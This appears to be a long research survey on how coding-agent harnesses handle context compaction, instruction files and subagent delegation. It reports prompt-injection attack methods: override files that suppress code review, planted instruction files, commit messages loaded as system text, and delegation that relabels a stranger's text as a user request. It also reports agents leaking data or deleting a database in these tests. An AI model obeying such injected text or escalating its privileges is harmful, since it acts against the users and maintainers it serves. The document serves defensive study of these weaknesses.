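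In a second experiment, agents had to rebuild an existing program under three rules: no copying of the original, no internet access, and no solution that merely wraps the original. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules and the tenth omitted 1.93. Each summary builds on the previous one, so a lost rule does not come back. Part of the increase may instead arise because runs with many compactions come disproportionately from models that lose more rules. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73 rules per summary on average, GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76 and Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51, although the summarising prompt included an explicit request for constraints that should persist.

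In the experiment, compacting earlier and more often made no clear difference to the benchmark scores of Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, so a developer who looked only at scores would have no reason to suspect that the rules had been lost. The experiment does not show that losing the rules made agents cheat, because the agents that cheated had started before the first compaction.

Wang and colleagues report much worse results. The methods they tested kept only 17% of user constraints on average. Most of the summarising models were small, and they often created long histories by joining separate conversations. Their chat histories contained 128 conversations on average, so a summariser could easily have treated an instruction from the first one as out of date. But no method kept more than 28.6% of the constraints in another test, which used real requirements from GitHub issues and the coding sessions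 that resolved them.

Users can make an instruction a little more likely to survive summarisation by calling it an important constraint. This raised the survival rate from 9.1% to 22.0% with one summariser and from 24.4% to 38.3% with another. Instructions near the end of the history usually survived more often, perhaps because they were closer to the request for a summary. In tool-use sessions, about 90% of constraints survived when the history had 10,000 tokens, but far fewer did at 100,000.

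The model that writes the summary can matter more than the one that acts on it. In Chen's tests, GLM-5.1 broke company policies in 7% of runs after reading its own summary and in 53% after reading one by DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A harness that saves money by having a cheaper model write the summary may therefore make an otherwise reliable agent less so. But Chen's summaries were unusually short. Lowering the limit from 300 words to 15 reduced the share of rules that survived summarization from 88% to 23%, so violation rates may be lower in harnesses that allow longer summaries.

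A fluent summary can also make it harder for an agent to notice that information is missing. *CliffCompaction* (2026) found that agents reread files when the harness had deleted tool results and left a visible gap, but seldom did so when it had replaced the results with a plausible summary. If the user stated a prohibition only in conversation, the agent usually can't recover it by rereading a file.

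Models seem to follow prohibitions less reliably as a conversation gets longer, even without compaction. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026), the worst-performing model, Mistral Large 3, obeyed prohibitions 73% of the time at the fifth turn and 33% at the sixteenth. Throughout the conversation, it still followed instructions to include something in every answer. Such instructions leave a visible example in each reply, which may make the model more likely to keep following them.

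### Keeping rules out of the summary

The simplest remedy is to exempt rules from summarising. Chen had the harness store each rule separately and copy it word for word into the context after every compaction. This reduced violations to zero for all seven models and added about 47 tokens. The agents also completed 99% of permitted actions, so the copied rule did not make them overcautious.

The harness has to identify which sentences are rules. Wang and colleagues used a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to read each user message as it arrived and add any standing instruction to a list, which the harness appended to the summary. The list kept over 90% of the constraints. In a test where guessing would be right half the time, compliance rose from about 54% to 93–96%. The small model read only the user's messages, so an instruction in a tool result could not enter the list directly.

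In Chen's tests, compaction did not increase violations of policies in the system message, but it raised violations by 50 points when the same policies came from the user. The main advantage of the system message here is that the harness leaves it unchanged. A harness could protect a user's rule in the same way without giving it the operator's rank.

Released agents already do some of this. *Harness Engineering* reports that Mistral Vibe puts earlier user messages back into the context after compaction. According to *Inside the Scaffold*, Codex restores its initial context, and Gemini CLI was the only agent in that study that checked its own summary. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) recommends that software deriving an agent's permissions from the user's request keep the user's messages word for word and ignore the summary.

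### The rule about the release branch

The user's rule in the failing-test example is at high risk of being lost because it prohibits an ordinary action, she stated it only once, near the start, and it exists only in the conversation. The stranger's comment increases the danger, because if a summary lists its request to push as a remaining step and omits the ban, the next context will contain a reason to push but not the rule against it. Something similar happened in the inbox test, where the summary presented the forbidden action as the task.

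She could put the rule in a project instruction file. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) explains that Claude Code reloads the CLAUDE.md file in the project's main folder after compaction. CLAUDE.md files in subfolders and rules limited to certain paths return only when the agent next touches a matching file. A push might never trigger that reload, so the rule belongs in the main folder's file. But it would then apply to every later session in the project, and anyone who can edit the repository could remove it.

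For a rule that concerns only this task, the harness should store her exact sentence and add it after each summary, still under the user role. The sentence is only about ten tokens long, so this would add little to the context. Keeping her exact words also helps keep the rule from being weakened. If she had written "don't push there", the harness would also need to store the branch's name, because "there" could later refer to a different branch.

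If she later permits the push, an old copy of the ban would wrongly block it, so the harness should also store her new message and keep the two in order. A comment or summary that claims she has given permission should not remove the rule. Because a model can fail to follow a rule in its context, the harness should also block the push in code, as the section on FIDES describes.

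## Twelve coding agents: what they load and with which role

Moving the rule about the release branch into a project instruction file helps only if the agent loads that file and gives it enough weight. Agents differ on both points, and vendors do not always document how their agents behave. In an audit published in September 2026, Li and colleagues at the University of Illinois worked out how twelve coding agents handle these files by analysing each harness's code and then recording what it sent to the model.

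### How the audit traced each source

The researchers built a tool called CORA. In its first stage, a language model (GPT-5.5) reads a harness's source code and lists the context sources, with a predicted role and scope for each. Every location counts as a separate source, so CLAUDE.md files in the user's home folder and in the project count as two.

A language model can make up plausible findings, so the second stage tests each one. CORA changes the harness so that it records every request to the model. GPT-5.5 then writes the test steps, such as creating a particular file in a particular folder. Ordinary code carries out the steps and puts a random string in the source. The model that wrote the steps never sees the string, so it cannot produce a match by guessing. CORA starts the agent, usually with a simple first message such as "hello", and looks for the string in the recorded request.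 The source's role is the role of the message that contains the string.

To establish scope, CORA starts the agent twice in the same project and once in a different folder:

| Where the string appears | Scope |
|---|---|
| In all three launches | All the user's projects |
| Only in the two launches in the project | That project |
| Only in the first launch, or in a changed form later | One session |

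The researchers also spent 40 hours listing the sources of two agents by hand. CORA had identified 28 of the 30 sources they found in Codex, with no false findings, and 38 of the 42 in Gemini CLI, with one false finding. Its *precision*, the share of its findings that were real, was therefore 100% for Codex and 97% for Gemini CLI. Its *recall*, the share of real sources it found, was 93% for Codex and about 90% for Gemini CLI.

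Nobody measured recall for the other ten agents, and a source that both CORA and the researchers missed would not show up in these figures. The method also needs the harness's source code. Claude Code is proprietary, so the researchers used a source map, a file in Anthropic's official package that links the released program to its original code. The results describe one version of each harness, and harnesses change quickly. The audit covers version 2.1.88 of Claude Code, while Anthropic's September 2026 documentation page *How Claude remembers your project* mentions version 2.1.239.

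### What the agents load

CORA identified 463 sources in the twelve harnesses and verified that 282 can carry someone else's text. It set aside 161, mostly because the vendor had fixed their text in the program or they only had room for a short value. The researchers checked these by hand and found that CORA was right about 156. One of the five mistakes concerned Aider, which copies the computer's language setting into its context after checking only the length and the characters. CORA could not set up a working test for the other 20 sources. The true number is therefore probably somewhat higher than 282.

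| Agent | Verified sources | System | User | Assistant | Tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 41 | 33 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Goose | 29 | 23 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini CLI | 27 | 17 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Pi-mono | 26 | 21 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenCode | 25 | 9 | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Hermes Agent | 24 | 15 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Cline | 22 | 9 | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| Codex | 20 | 12 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Qwen Code | 20 | 13 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
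| Kimi CLI | 17 | 11 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Aider | 16 | 9 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Code | 15 | 11 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Overall, 64.9% of the sources enter as system text, 21.3% as user text, 10.6% as tool text and 3.2% as assistant text. The count uses only these four roles, so "system" apparently includes developer messages, which have their own role in OpenAI's interface.

| Kind of source | Number | Share, % |
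|---|---|---|
| Configuration files | 97 | 34.4 |
| Skills, MCP servers, subagents and other add-ons | 79 | 28.0 |
| Memory and instruction files | 68 | 24.1 |
| Data about the environment, or text generated at run time | 38 | 13.5 |

These figures count the places an agent can load text from, not how much text it loads. An agent that looks for skills in four folders has four sources, and many sources are empty in an ordinary session. OpenClaw has 41 sources, nearly three times as many as Claude Code, but that does not make it nearly three times as risky.

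A high role is appropriate for some sources, such as a user's own settings in her home folder, which should have authority over what strangers write. It becomes a problem when other people can write to the source. Of the 282 sources, 181 (64.2%) have project scope, and many of these are files in the repository, where any contributor can propose a change.

Users rarely see any of this text. Anthropic's *Explore the context window* describes a typical session in which Claude Code loads 7,850 tokens before the user types a 45-token request, and none of the loaded text appears in the terminal. A little over half of it is the vendor's system prompt, and the rest is instruction files, saved notes, tool names, skill descriptions and data about the environment.

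### The same file under different roles

Vendors disagree about how much authority a project instruction file should have. The table shows what Li and colleagues found for six of the agents.

| Agent | Project instruction file | Skill descriptions | Data about the project folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | User | User | System: branch, status and recent commit messages |
| Codex | User | Developer | User: folder path, date, network policy |
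| Gemini CLI | System, or user if loaded during the session | System | User: names of files and folders |
| Cline | System | System | User: names of files, open files |
| Kimi CLI | System | System, except from one folder | User: recent commits, only for a subagent that explores code |
| OpenCode | System or developer | Developer | System: status of the repository |

(For OpenCode's instruction file, the paper's main text gives the system role and its appendix gives the developer role. Both outrank the user.)

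The difference matters when the file conflicts with what the user says. Suppose AGENTS.md contains an instruction to push finished fixes to the release branch, and the user forbids it. In Codex, the file and the user's message have the same role, and the user's message takes precedence because it comes later. In Cline, the file arrives as system text, so a model that follows the instruction hierarchy strictly would follow the file and push. OpenAI's Model Spec supports Codex's choice, because it treats AGENTS.md as text that has authority only if the user delegates it, so the file should not outrank the user.

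A company that wants its rules to override an individual developer's wishes has a reason to put them in the system role. Claude Code has a separate file for such rules, which an administrator installs on every machine and users cannot exclude. According to the audit, however, this file also enters as user text. Claude Code loads it before the user's and the project's files, and Anthropic says that another kind of rule gets higher priority when it is loaded later. If the same logic applies here, company policy has the lowest priority in a conflict. Anthropic recommends enforced settings for any rule that must be followed, and warns that Claude may choose arbitrarily between two contradictory instructions.

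Claude Code's treatment of commit messages is harder to defend. When it starts in a repository, it runs several git commands and puts the results, including the five most recent commit messages, in the system prompt. The project's own instruction file enters one level lower, so it has less authority than the commit messages, even though the maintainers review it and it is less certain who wrote the commit messages. This placement also goes against Anthropic's advice to other developers to keep tool output out of system messages, since the commit messages are command output.

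### Text that outsiders write and nobody checks

When a maintainer asks an agent to review a stranger's proposed change, the harness may load parts of the proposal as instructions before the review begins, even though the maintainer usually expects the agent to read the changed code as material for the review. Depending on the agent, the parts loaded as instructions include commit messages, file and folder names, and instruction files the stranger added. Rejecting the proposal later doesn't prevent this, because the text is already in the context.

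Agents also search for instruction files in different places. Claude Code and Codex start in the current folder and search upwards. Gemini CLI also searches downwards, through up to 200 folders, and loads every GEMINI.md it finds. In one of the audit's demonstrations, a user read the instruction files in the main folders of an unfamiliar repository before starting the agent. Gemini CLI then loaded another one from a deeply nested folder that appeared to hold only build output.

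Claude Code loads instruction files from subfolders only when the agent opens a file there. This keeps irrelevant guidance out of the context. But if a downloaded archive includes a CLAUDE.md file and the agent opens another file in the same folder, the instructions in CLAUDE.md enter as user text, whereas the same words in an ordinary tool result would have the lowest role.

A reviewer may also see less than the agent does. In another demonstration, GitHub's normal view shortened a long commit message, so the maintainer would have had to expand it to see the part that addressed the agent. HTML comments can create the same mismatch, because websites that display Markdown normally hide them. Anthropic says that Claude Code deletes block-level HTML comments from CLAUDE.md before loading it, so that people can leave notes for each other without using tokens. Apparently by accident, this also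 keeps out instructions that a reviewer would miss on the formatted page. The agent still sees the comments if it opens the file with its ordinary reading tool.

Some harnesses check the folder or file before loading it. According to *Harness Engineering*, Gemini CLI loads context files only from folders the user has marked as trusted. Hermes Agent scans each file for typical injection phrases and, if it finds one, blocks the whole file, including any legitimate rules. According to OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*, Codex ignores the settings, hooks (commands that run automatically at certain points) and rules in an untrusted project's `.codex` folder. AGENTS.md is normally outside that folder.

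Folder-level trust does little to protect the maintainer, because she can't work in her own repository without trusting it, and the stranger's proposal arrives inside it. The harness would need to distinguish files on the branch that the maintainers control from files that the proposal adds or changes. Git records that difference, but a trust decision about the whole folder does not use it.

### When one file replaces another

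Many harnesses load only the first instruction file they find. Hermes Agent looks for HERMES.md, then AGENTS.md, then CLAUDE.md, then the rules of another coding tool. OpenCode and Pi-mono prefer AGENTS.md to CLAUDE.md. Loading only one file saves space and prevents duplicates, but it also lets someone keep a trusted file out of the context by adding one that ranks higher.

If a folder contains AGENTS.override.md, Codex loads it instead of AGENTS.md. OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md* recommends the override file for temporary changes that leave the original intact. The feature is convenient as long as the person who adds the override is entitled to do so.

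Li and colleagues set up a repository in which Codex automatically reviewed each proposed change, then proposed a change with a serious security flaw in a new folder. With the repository's normal AGENTS.md, Codex reported the flaw and asked for changes. When the same proposal also included an override file that limited the scope of the review, Codex found nothing and approved it. The review prompt was the same both times. The workflow took the review rules from the branch under review, and reading them from the main branch would have been safer.

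Skills have similar problems. Kimi CLI checks a list of skill folders and uses only the first that exists, so an empty folder can hide all the skills in the others. When two skills have the same name, OpenClaw and OpenCode keep the one they find last, and Goose keeps the one it finds first. None of these agents considers who wrote the copies when choosing between them, so a user who has installed a well-known skill can end up running a different one with the same name.

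OpenCode can also load instruction files from a web address. Whoever controls that address can change the agent's instructions without a commit that anyone could review.

### Text that returns in later sessions

An agent can give an outsider's text more influence by copying it into a file that the harness loads automatically. Li and colleagues call this *context privilege escalation* and define two forms of it. Let source *j* have content *s*ⱼ, role ρⱼ and scope σⱼ, and let its text reappear in source *k*:

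role escalation: ρⱼ < ρₖ and sⱼ ≃ sₖ

scope escalation: σⱼ < σₖ and sⱼ ≃ sₖ

The sign ≃ means the two texts are the same or similar. A wider scope ranks higher. If an agent copies part of the stranger's comment into AGENTS.md, both conditions hold. The text moves from the tool role to the user or system role, and its scope widens from one session to every later session in the project.

In the Gemini CLI demonstration, the user ran the agent in a sandbox meant to confine it to the project folder. But the agent's built-in tool for saving memories worked outside the sandbox and could write to the memory file shared by all the user's projects. The harness then reloaded its memory, so the text from the unfamiliar repository took effect in the same session. That text would have stayed in the memory file after the user deleted the repository.

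In another demonstration, a Cline user told the model to check an issue, ignore any injected instructions, and print them for him instead. The model recognised the injection and printed it. But Cline reads tool calls from the model's ordinary text, so it treated part of the printed passage as a request to write files, including a rules file that Cline loads as system text at the start of a session. A better model would not have helped, because the model had already recognised the attack.

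Configuration files are especially sensitive because they can determine which files the harness loads and which commands need approval. Ten of the twelve agents could change their own configuration in a mode that lets them work without asking for permission. Claude Code and Aider still asked the user first.

Saved notes are often useful, and some agents write them by default. The files that hold them can have both people and agents as authors. *SemaClaw* (2026), a paper on personal agents, lists half a dozen standard files for an agent's persona, rules, plans and memory, and reports that people write some, agents maintain others, and both contribute to the rest.

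Claude Code keeps the user's instructions in CLAUDE.md and its own notes in a separate folder. At the start of each session, it loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index to these notes, whichever is shorter. A note's documented fields record its type and when Claude last wrote it, but not where the information came from. Claude Code deletes session transcripts after a set period but keeps notes until the user or Claude removes them, so a note can outlive the only record of the session that produced it. If the note contains a sentence from a stranger's comment, the user has no easy way to find out.

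### How often agents loaded and followed the copied text

CORA also tested how easily text moves between sources. Within each agent, it paired every verified source with those that had a higher role or a wider scope. This gave 1,761 candidate paths, of which 940 raise the role, 640 widen the scope and 181 do both. OpenClaw accounts for 468 of the paths, since the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of sources.

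Each test had two sessions. In the first, the lower source contained an instruction to copy some text into the higher source. CORA then deleted the original and started a second session with an unrelated task, such as summarising the project. It checked whether the copied text had reached the context and whether the agent acted on it.

| Agents | Model | Paths | Loaded, % | Acted on, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
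| All twelve | GPT-5.4 mini | 1,761 | 73 | 58 |
| All twelve | GPT-5.5 | 1,761 | 75 | 59 |
| Claude Code | GPT-5.4 mini | 51 | 96 | 96 |
| Claude Code | GPT-5.5 | 51 | 88 | 75 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51 | 78 | 78 |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.6 | 51 | 71 | 61 |
| Gemini CLI | GPT-5.4 mini | 102 | 99 | 72 |
| Gemini CLI | GPT-5.5 | 102 | 100 | 64 |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 102 | 88 | 64 |
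| Gemini CLI | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 102 | 80 | 64 |

The percentages in the last column are success rates for harmless requests in the copied text, such as running a script that prints a greeting or adding a tag to the answer. They don't show how often harmful attacks would succeed. A model that has learned to resist suspicious requests has little reason to refuse these, but might well refuse to approve a stranger's code. Many of the paths also begin in a source that an outsider can't easily reach, such as a settings file. However, CORA used one simple template for its instructions, and a person who adapted the wording to each agent might do better. Li and colleagues offer the last column mainly for reference.

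The "loaded" column is more informative because it shows that a path exists. Some paths failed for technical reasons. For instance, a folder name can hold a random string but not a full instruction, and some sources load only after the user switches on a feature. These obstacles are the same for every model, so the differences within one harness must come mostly from the models. Opus 4.6 presumably copied the text less often than GPT-5.4 mini. Once the text loaded, however, the Claude models usually followed it. Sonnet 4.6 did so in all 40 cases, and Opus 4.6 in 31 of 36.

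This suggests that a model is more likely to stop an injection when it first reads it than after the harness has reloaded the same text from a trusted place. But the test was not designed to compare the two, and the first step, writing to a file, is a more conspicuous request than printing a greeting. Anthropic and Google have also released newer models since then. The user's request probably matters too. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of repositories with planted instructions because they think developers shape the risk through the task they delegate, the wording they use and the skills they supply. But the audit's second session always used a harmless, unrelated task.

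### A published list of context sources

Li and colleagues propose that vendors publish a *context manifest*, a list of a harness's context sources with their roles, scopes and loading rules. They compare it to a software bill of materials, which lists a program's components. When someone discovers a flaw in a widely used library, a company can search these lists for programs that include the library. It could likewise search context manifests for agents that load commit messages as system text.

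The comparison makes sense because instruction files and add-ons spread through the same channels as code. *Coding Assistants Threaten the Software Supply Chain* identifies MCP servers and rules files as new weak points in that chain, since both can bring malicious text into an agent's context.

The paper does not specify a format. Part of a manifest for Claude Code might look like this, based on the audit and Anthropic's documentation:

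| Source | Who can write to it | Role | Scope | Loading rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAUDE.md in the main folder | Contributors, once the user has their branch on her machine | User | Project | At the start, and again after compaction |
| CLAUDE.md in a subfolder | The same, and authors of downloaded material | User | Project | When Claude reads a file in that subfolder |
| Five latest commit messages | Authors of those commits | System | Session | At the start |
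| Index of saved notes | Claude, under the influence of anything it has read | User | Project | At the start, up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes |

The second column is an addition to the proposal, but it makes the faults easier to see. The third row pairs little control over authorship with the highest role, which readers would otherwise have to work out for themselves.

An agent's context depends on the folder where the user starts the agent and on everything the agent opens afterwards, whereas the components listed in a finished program's bill of materials stay the same until the next release. A context manifest can therefore only give the rules for loading sources, so the user also needs a log of what the harness loaded in her session.

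Vendors could check a manifest before each release with the audit's method. They would put a random string in every listed source, start the agent, and compare the recorded role and scope with those in the manifest. This would catch wrong entries but not missing ones. Finding missing entries requires searching the code, and CORA's search missed 2 of 30 sources in Codex and 4 of 42 in Gemini CLI.

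### What Anthropic and OpenAI already document

Much of what a manifest would contain is already public for the two best-known agents, though it is spread over several pages.

| Question | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Which instruction files load? | Documented | Documented |
| What happens when there are several? | All load, and those nearest the current folder come last | One per folder, and those nearest the current folder come last |
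| Which role do they have? | User message after the system prompt | Not in the guide to AGENTS.md |
| Is there a size limit? | 4 MiB per file | 32 KiB for all project files together, by default |
| How can the user check what loaded? | A command in the session, or an automatic log | Log files, or asking Codex |

Bolin's article on the Codex agent loop gives the role, but a user who reads only the guide would not learn it. The size limit also matters for safety. According to OpenAI, Codex starts at the top of the project and stops adding files when it reaches the limit. So in a large project, the rules closest to the code may be missing.

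OpenAI suggests asking Codex to list the instruction sources it has loaded. This is convenient, but the model writes the answer and can make mistakes, and instructions in a hostile file could make it omit a source. The log files are better evidence because the harness writes them. Claude Code's log is more detailed because it can record when and why each instruction file loads.

By May 2026, Anthropic had documented that Claude Code puts the Git branch, status and recent commits at the very end of the system prompt, so Li and colleagues' claim that vendors typically leave environment data undocumented is not quite right for this agent. OpenAI had also documented the override file by then. At least two of the audit's demonstrations thus relied on publicly documented behaviour, so the problem in those cases was the rule itself rather than a lack of documentation.

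Documentation also goes out of date quickly. In September, Anthropic stated that Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md and not AGENTS.md, and told users with an AGENTS.md file to import it. In a later version of its page on the context window, Anthropic says that AGENTS.md files can load in place of CLAUDE.md. An AGENTS.md file that previously had no effect on Claude Code may now affect it, even if nothing in the repository has changed. A useful manifest would need a version number and a list of changes.

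The researchers reported their findings to the vendors or maintainers of all twelve agents. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged them, and Codex, Gemini CLI and Cline have released new versions to reduce the threats. The paper does not describe the changes, so users cannot tell which faults remain. The researchers are also discussing other measures with vendors, including using fewer context sources and filtering text designed to gain a higher role.

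### The case against publishing

One objection is that a manifest would also help attackers, who could look up which sources have the highest role and who can write to them. Because of this risk, Li and colleagues withhold some details of their attacks until vendors have responded.

Keeping the list of sources private gives little protection. Most of these harnesses are open source, and CORA shows that a language model can extract over 90% of the sources from the code. Even a closed harness runs on the user's own computer, where someone with enough skill can record what it sends. An attacker needs to recover the list only once for each agent, while ordinary users and companies would all have to repeat the work, so secrecy hinders defenders more than attackers. This argument is weaker for agents that run entirely on a vendor's servers, where outsiders can't see the code or the requests.

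A better reason for hesitation is that vendors change their harnesses constantly, and an outdated list could lead a company to trust an agent it should not. Promising to keep the list stable could also slow down improvements. An automatic test at each release would reduce the first problem, and a manifest that describes only the current version would not commit the vendor to keeping the next one the same.

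A manifest also doesn't change the roles an agent assigns. A user who learns that Claude Code loads commit messages as system text can avoid starting it on a stranger's branch, but she cannot give the messages a lower role. Only the vendor can do that, and publishing the fact in May did not by itself lead Anthropic to do so before the audit. A manifest would mainly help by letting large customers and researchers compare agents and press for changes.

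## Subagents and scheduled tasks: text that gains a higher role

Text can also gain a higher role without passing through a file. When an agent hands part of its work to a subagent, the harness builds a new context and usually instructs the subagent by sending the task the main agent wrote as a user message. The subagent's model then receives another model's text under the role of the person who started the session.

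Harnesses rebuild contexts on other occasions too:

| Occasion | Text the harness reuses | New role |
|---|---|---|
| Delegating a task | The main agent's description of the task | User |
| Resuming an unfinished goal | The goal the agent stored earlier | User |
| Running a scheduled job | The prompt the agent saved for that time | User |
| Starting a custom subagent | The file that defines the subagent | System |

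When the main agent writes instructions for a subagent or a scheduled task, it may take some of the text from a tool result. He et al. call the text's resulting move to a higher role *instruction privilege escalation*.

### Level of origin and assigned level

They use the three levels from their comparison of interfaces (tool, user and system-effective) and place a custom subagent's instructions at the highest. For a piece of text *c*, P(c) is the level at which it first enters the agent, and P_har⁽ᵏ⁾(c) is the level the harness assigns after *k* rebuilds. Escalation has occurred if

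P_har⁽ᵏ⁾(c) > P(c)

A text's level of origin depends on how it arrived, not on its file name. A README that the agent opens with its reading tool starts at tool level, while an AGENTS.md file that Codex loads automatically starts at user level. Escalation changes only the label, so it can happen to harmless text and need not lead to any action. Li and colleagues independently defined a similar change between two context sources, such as a comment and a saved file, whereas the definition here applies to the text itself as it moves from one context to the next.

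The definition works best when the main agent copies text word for word. He et al. assign no level to a model's own output, so a paraphrase's level of origin is less clear.

### The same request under two roles

He et al. gave Codex, running on GPT-5.5, a repository containing a request to start a server. The server let outsiders run commands on the machine, as its code plainly showed. When the agent read the request as a tool result, it inspected the code and refused. In another run, the agent passed the request to a subagent, and the harness delivered the request as a user message. The subagent, which used the same model, started the server.

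The two runs differed in context as well as role. The subagent started with a fresh context, without the files the main agent had read, and it didn't inspect the server's code first, so the missing context may explain some of the change. A cleaner test would put the same words into the same context and change only the role.

Still, the text's role gives the subagent good reason to comply, because developers train models to follow user messages and distrust instructions in tool results. The subagent receives the text with its assigned level, P_har(c), but not its level of origin. Attacks that forge a user message rely on the model misreading a boundary, but here the boundary is genuine because the harness wrote it. Training a model to obey the hierarchy more strictly would not help, because the subagent is already obeying it.

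*Conflux* (Buckley and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) gives a short proof that a fixed rule based only on the model's text and the user's request cannot always authorise actions correctly. Suppose the same document appears in two runs, written in one by someone who may authorise an action and in the other by an attacker who may not. The rule must give the same result in both runs, so it either permits an unauthorised action or blocks a legitimate one. Avoiding this error requires knowing who wrote the document, and that information has to come from outside the model.

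The proof assumes a worst-case model, so it doesn't show how often mistakes happen. A model can also refuse a request because the action is plainly harmful, no matter who asks for it. That would not protect the release branch in the repository example, because pushing code is not plainly harmful.

Vendors have a reason to give delegated tasks the user role, because a subagent would have nothing to do if its instructions had no authority. Anthropic's constitution states that a Claude model directing subagents acts as their operator or user, and that anything they send back counts as information rather than instructions. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a model's own messages have no authority by default. A sentence therefore gains the user's authority when a harness copies it from one of those messages into a subagent's user message.

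### Results in six coding agents

The main experiment used six coding agents, each with one model. The user asked for help setting up and starting a small to-do application from a repository that contained the attacker's files. The attacker had 13 objectives: four to leak data, three to tamper with the system, four to delete or disrupt something, and two to gain remote control. The attacker's text could enter only through a tool. The harmful code was in readable Python, so hidden code could not explain a success in the delegation tests.

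As a baseline, the researchers left the attack at tool level and tried three published methods, with up to ten attempts per objective. The table covers runs in which the agent could act without permission checks.

| Agent and model | Best baseline method, objectives reached | Delegation, objectives reached | Success per attempt, % | Success once relabelled, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | 0 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 31.7 | 100 |
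| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 0 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 7 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 61.7 | 96.2 |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3.7 Max | 1 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 61.7 | 100 |
| Kimi, Kimi 3 | 0 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 64.9 | 96.2 |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 72.5 | 96.2 |

Three of the agents also offer automatic permission checks, but these checks relied on the same labels, and delegation achieved all 13 objectives with them switched on. The baselines achieved none of the 13 objectives in 22 of 27 results, counting those with and without checks.

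The average success rate across the nine setups was 97.3%, but this counts only attempts in which the text had already gained the user role. When every attempt is counted, the average of the nine rates is about 65%. The difference is largest for Claude Code, whose main agent passed the task on in only about one attempt in three. When it did, the subagent carried out the task every time. One of its subagents deleted the application's database, then warned the user and asked whether she had wanted this.

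The researchers apparently stopped trying each objective after the first success, so each rate is based on 13 successes and is probably a little too high. The baseline is also an imperfect comparison because it used other people's attacks, while the delegation tests used wording the researchers had adapted to the agents. A closer control would have kept their own requests at tool level, as in the Codex demonstration.

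Attacks that reached the system level worked through a custom subagent's definition. They succeeded in 80.3% of attempts on average and achieved all 13 objectives in all nine setups. These attacks hid the harmful code in a separate script, which the subagent usually did not inspect. When the definition stated the harmful behaviour openly, the attacks succeeded in only 55 of the 117 combinations of objective and setup. OpenCode carried out all 13 objectives, and Claude Code carried out none. The 80.3% therefore reflects concealment as well as the high role, which does not make a model follow every instruction it reads.

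The 80.3% also excludes the earlier step of installing the subagent, which succeeded in 46.2% of trials on Claude Code and up to 100% on others. It therefore isn't comparable with the 97.3%, which is measured from a different starting point.

Stored goals and scheduled jobs had the same weakness. He et al. tested scheduled jobs in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, and stored goals in Codex, and each route reached all 13 objectives. A scheduled job is especially hard to trace because the text may return long after the session in which the agent read it.

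Harnesses can avoid some of this. In Qwen Code, only the user can set a goal, and the agent receives a reminder that a goal exists but not the goal's text. The agent has to fetch that text through a tool, so it does not enter the context as a user message.

### The issue comment after one delegation

Suppose the main agent in the repository example gives a subagent a task that includes both the stranger's diagnosis and his request to push.

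| Stage | Label lost | Label kept |
|---|---|---|
| Main agent reads the comment | Tool result, with the stranger's name | The same |
| Main agent writes the task | Apply the fix, then push it to the release branch | The same, and the harness records that the push came from the stranger |
| Subagent receives | The task as a user message | The user's own request as a user message, then the task with a note of where the push came from |
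| Appropriate action under the hierarchy | Apply the fix and push it | Apply the fix, leave the release branch alone and report the request |

Without the label, the subagent does not know that a stranger suggested the push or that the user forbade it. Its new context does not automatically include the earlier conversation, so the ban can be lost. Passing on the user's exact words would restore the ban even if the harness could not trace where the push came from.

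The main agent might instead tell the subagent to follow the steps in the issue. The subagent then opens the comment itself and receives it as a tool result, so the comment doesn't gain a higher role. But the main agent's instruction to follow it arrives as a user message, which under OpenAI's rules gives the comment some of the user's authority. Labeling the comment correctly would not prevent this. The harness would also have to show that the instruction came from the main agent and not the user.

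### Carrying the original label

He and colleagues propose no remedies, but their definition suggests that the harness should never assign text a higher level than its level of origin. This rule is easy to apply to copied text, but an agent often rewrites what it has read before delegating. *AGATE* (2026), which describes a defence that tracks where data came from, notes that rewritten values and legitimate reuse are difficult for checks that compare content.

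A harness could instead give everything the model writes the lowest trust label in its context. This would cover paraphrases of low-trust text, but every task delegated after the first tool result would be labeled at tool level. A subagent that strictly ignored instructions at that level would then do no work.

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt use the label to decide which actions the system permits, instead of asking the model to interpret it. Their system, Conflux, records everyone whose information influenced an action and checks all of them against the organisation's existing permissions:

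permit(a) if DC(e, a) ≠ ∅ and P(u, a) holds for every u in DC(e, a)

DC(e, a) is the set of people or agents who influenced action *a* in run *e*, and P(u, a) means that *u* may perform *a*. The system refuses the action if the set is unknown or empty. The rule also covers paraphrases, as long as the record of influence is accurate.

In the repository example, Conflux would block the push to the release branch because the stranger has no right to push there. But his diagnosis also influenced the fix, so the same rule would stop the agent from committing the fix to any branch. The agent could avoid this by finishing its work before reading the comment, but then it could not use the diagnosis.

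The user might want to authorise the stranger's contribution explicitly. Conflux's formal model includes such delegation, but the running system does not yet enable it. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt also make no claim about how many legitimate tasks the system completes. Their AgentDojo tests only read data, so they don't show whether it blocks harmful actions in practice. FIDES, described in its own section, propagates labels in code and has more test results.

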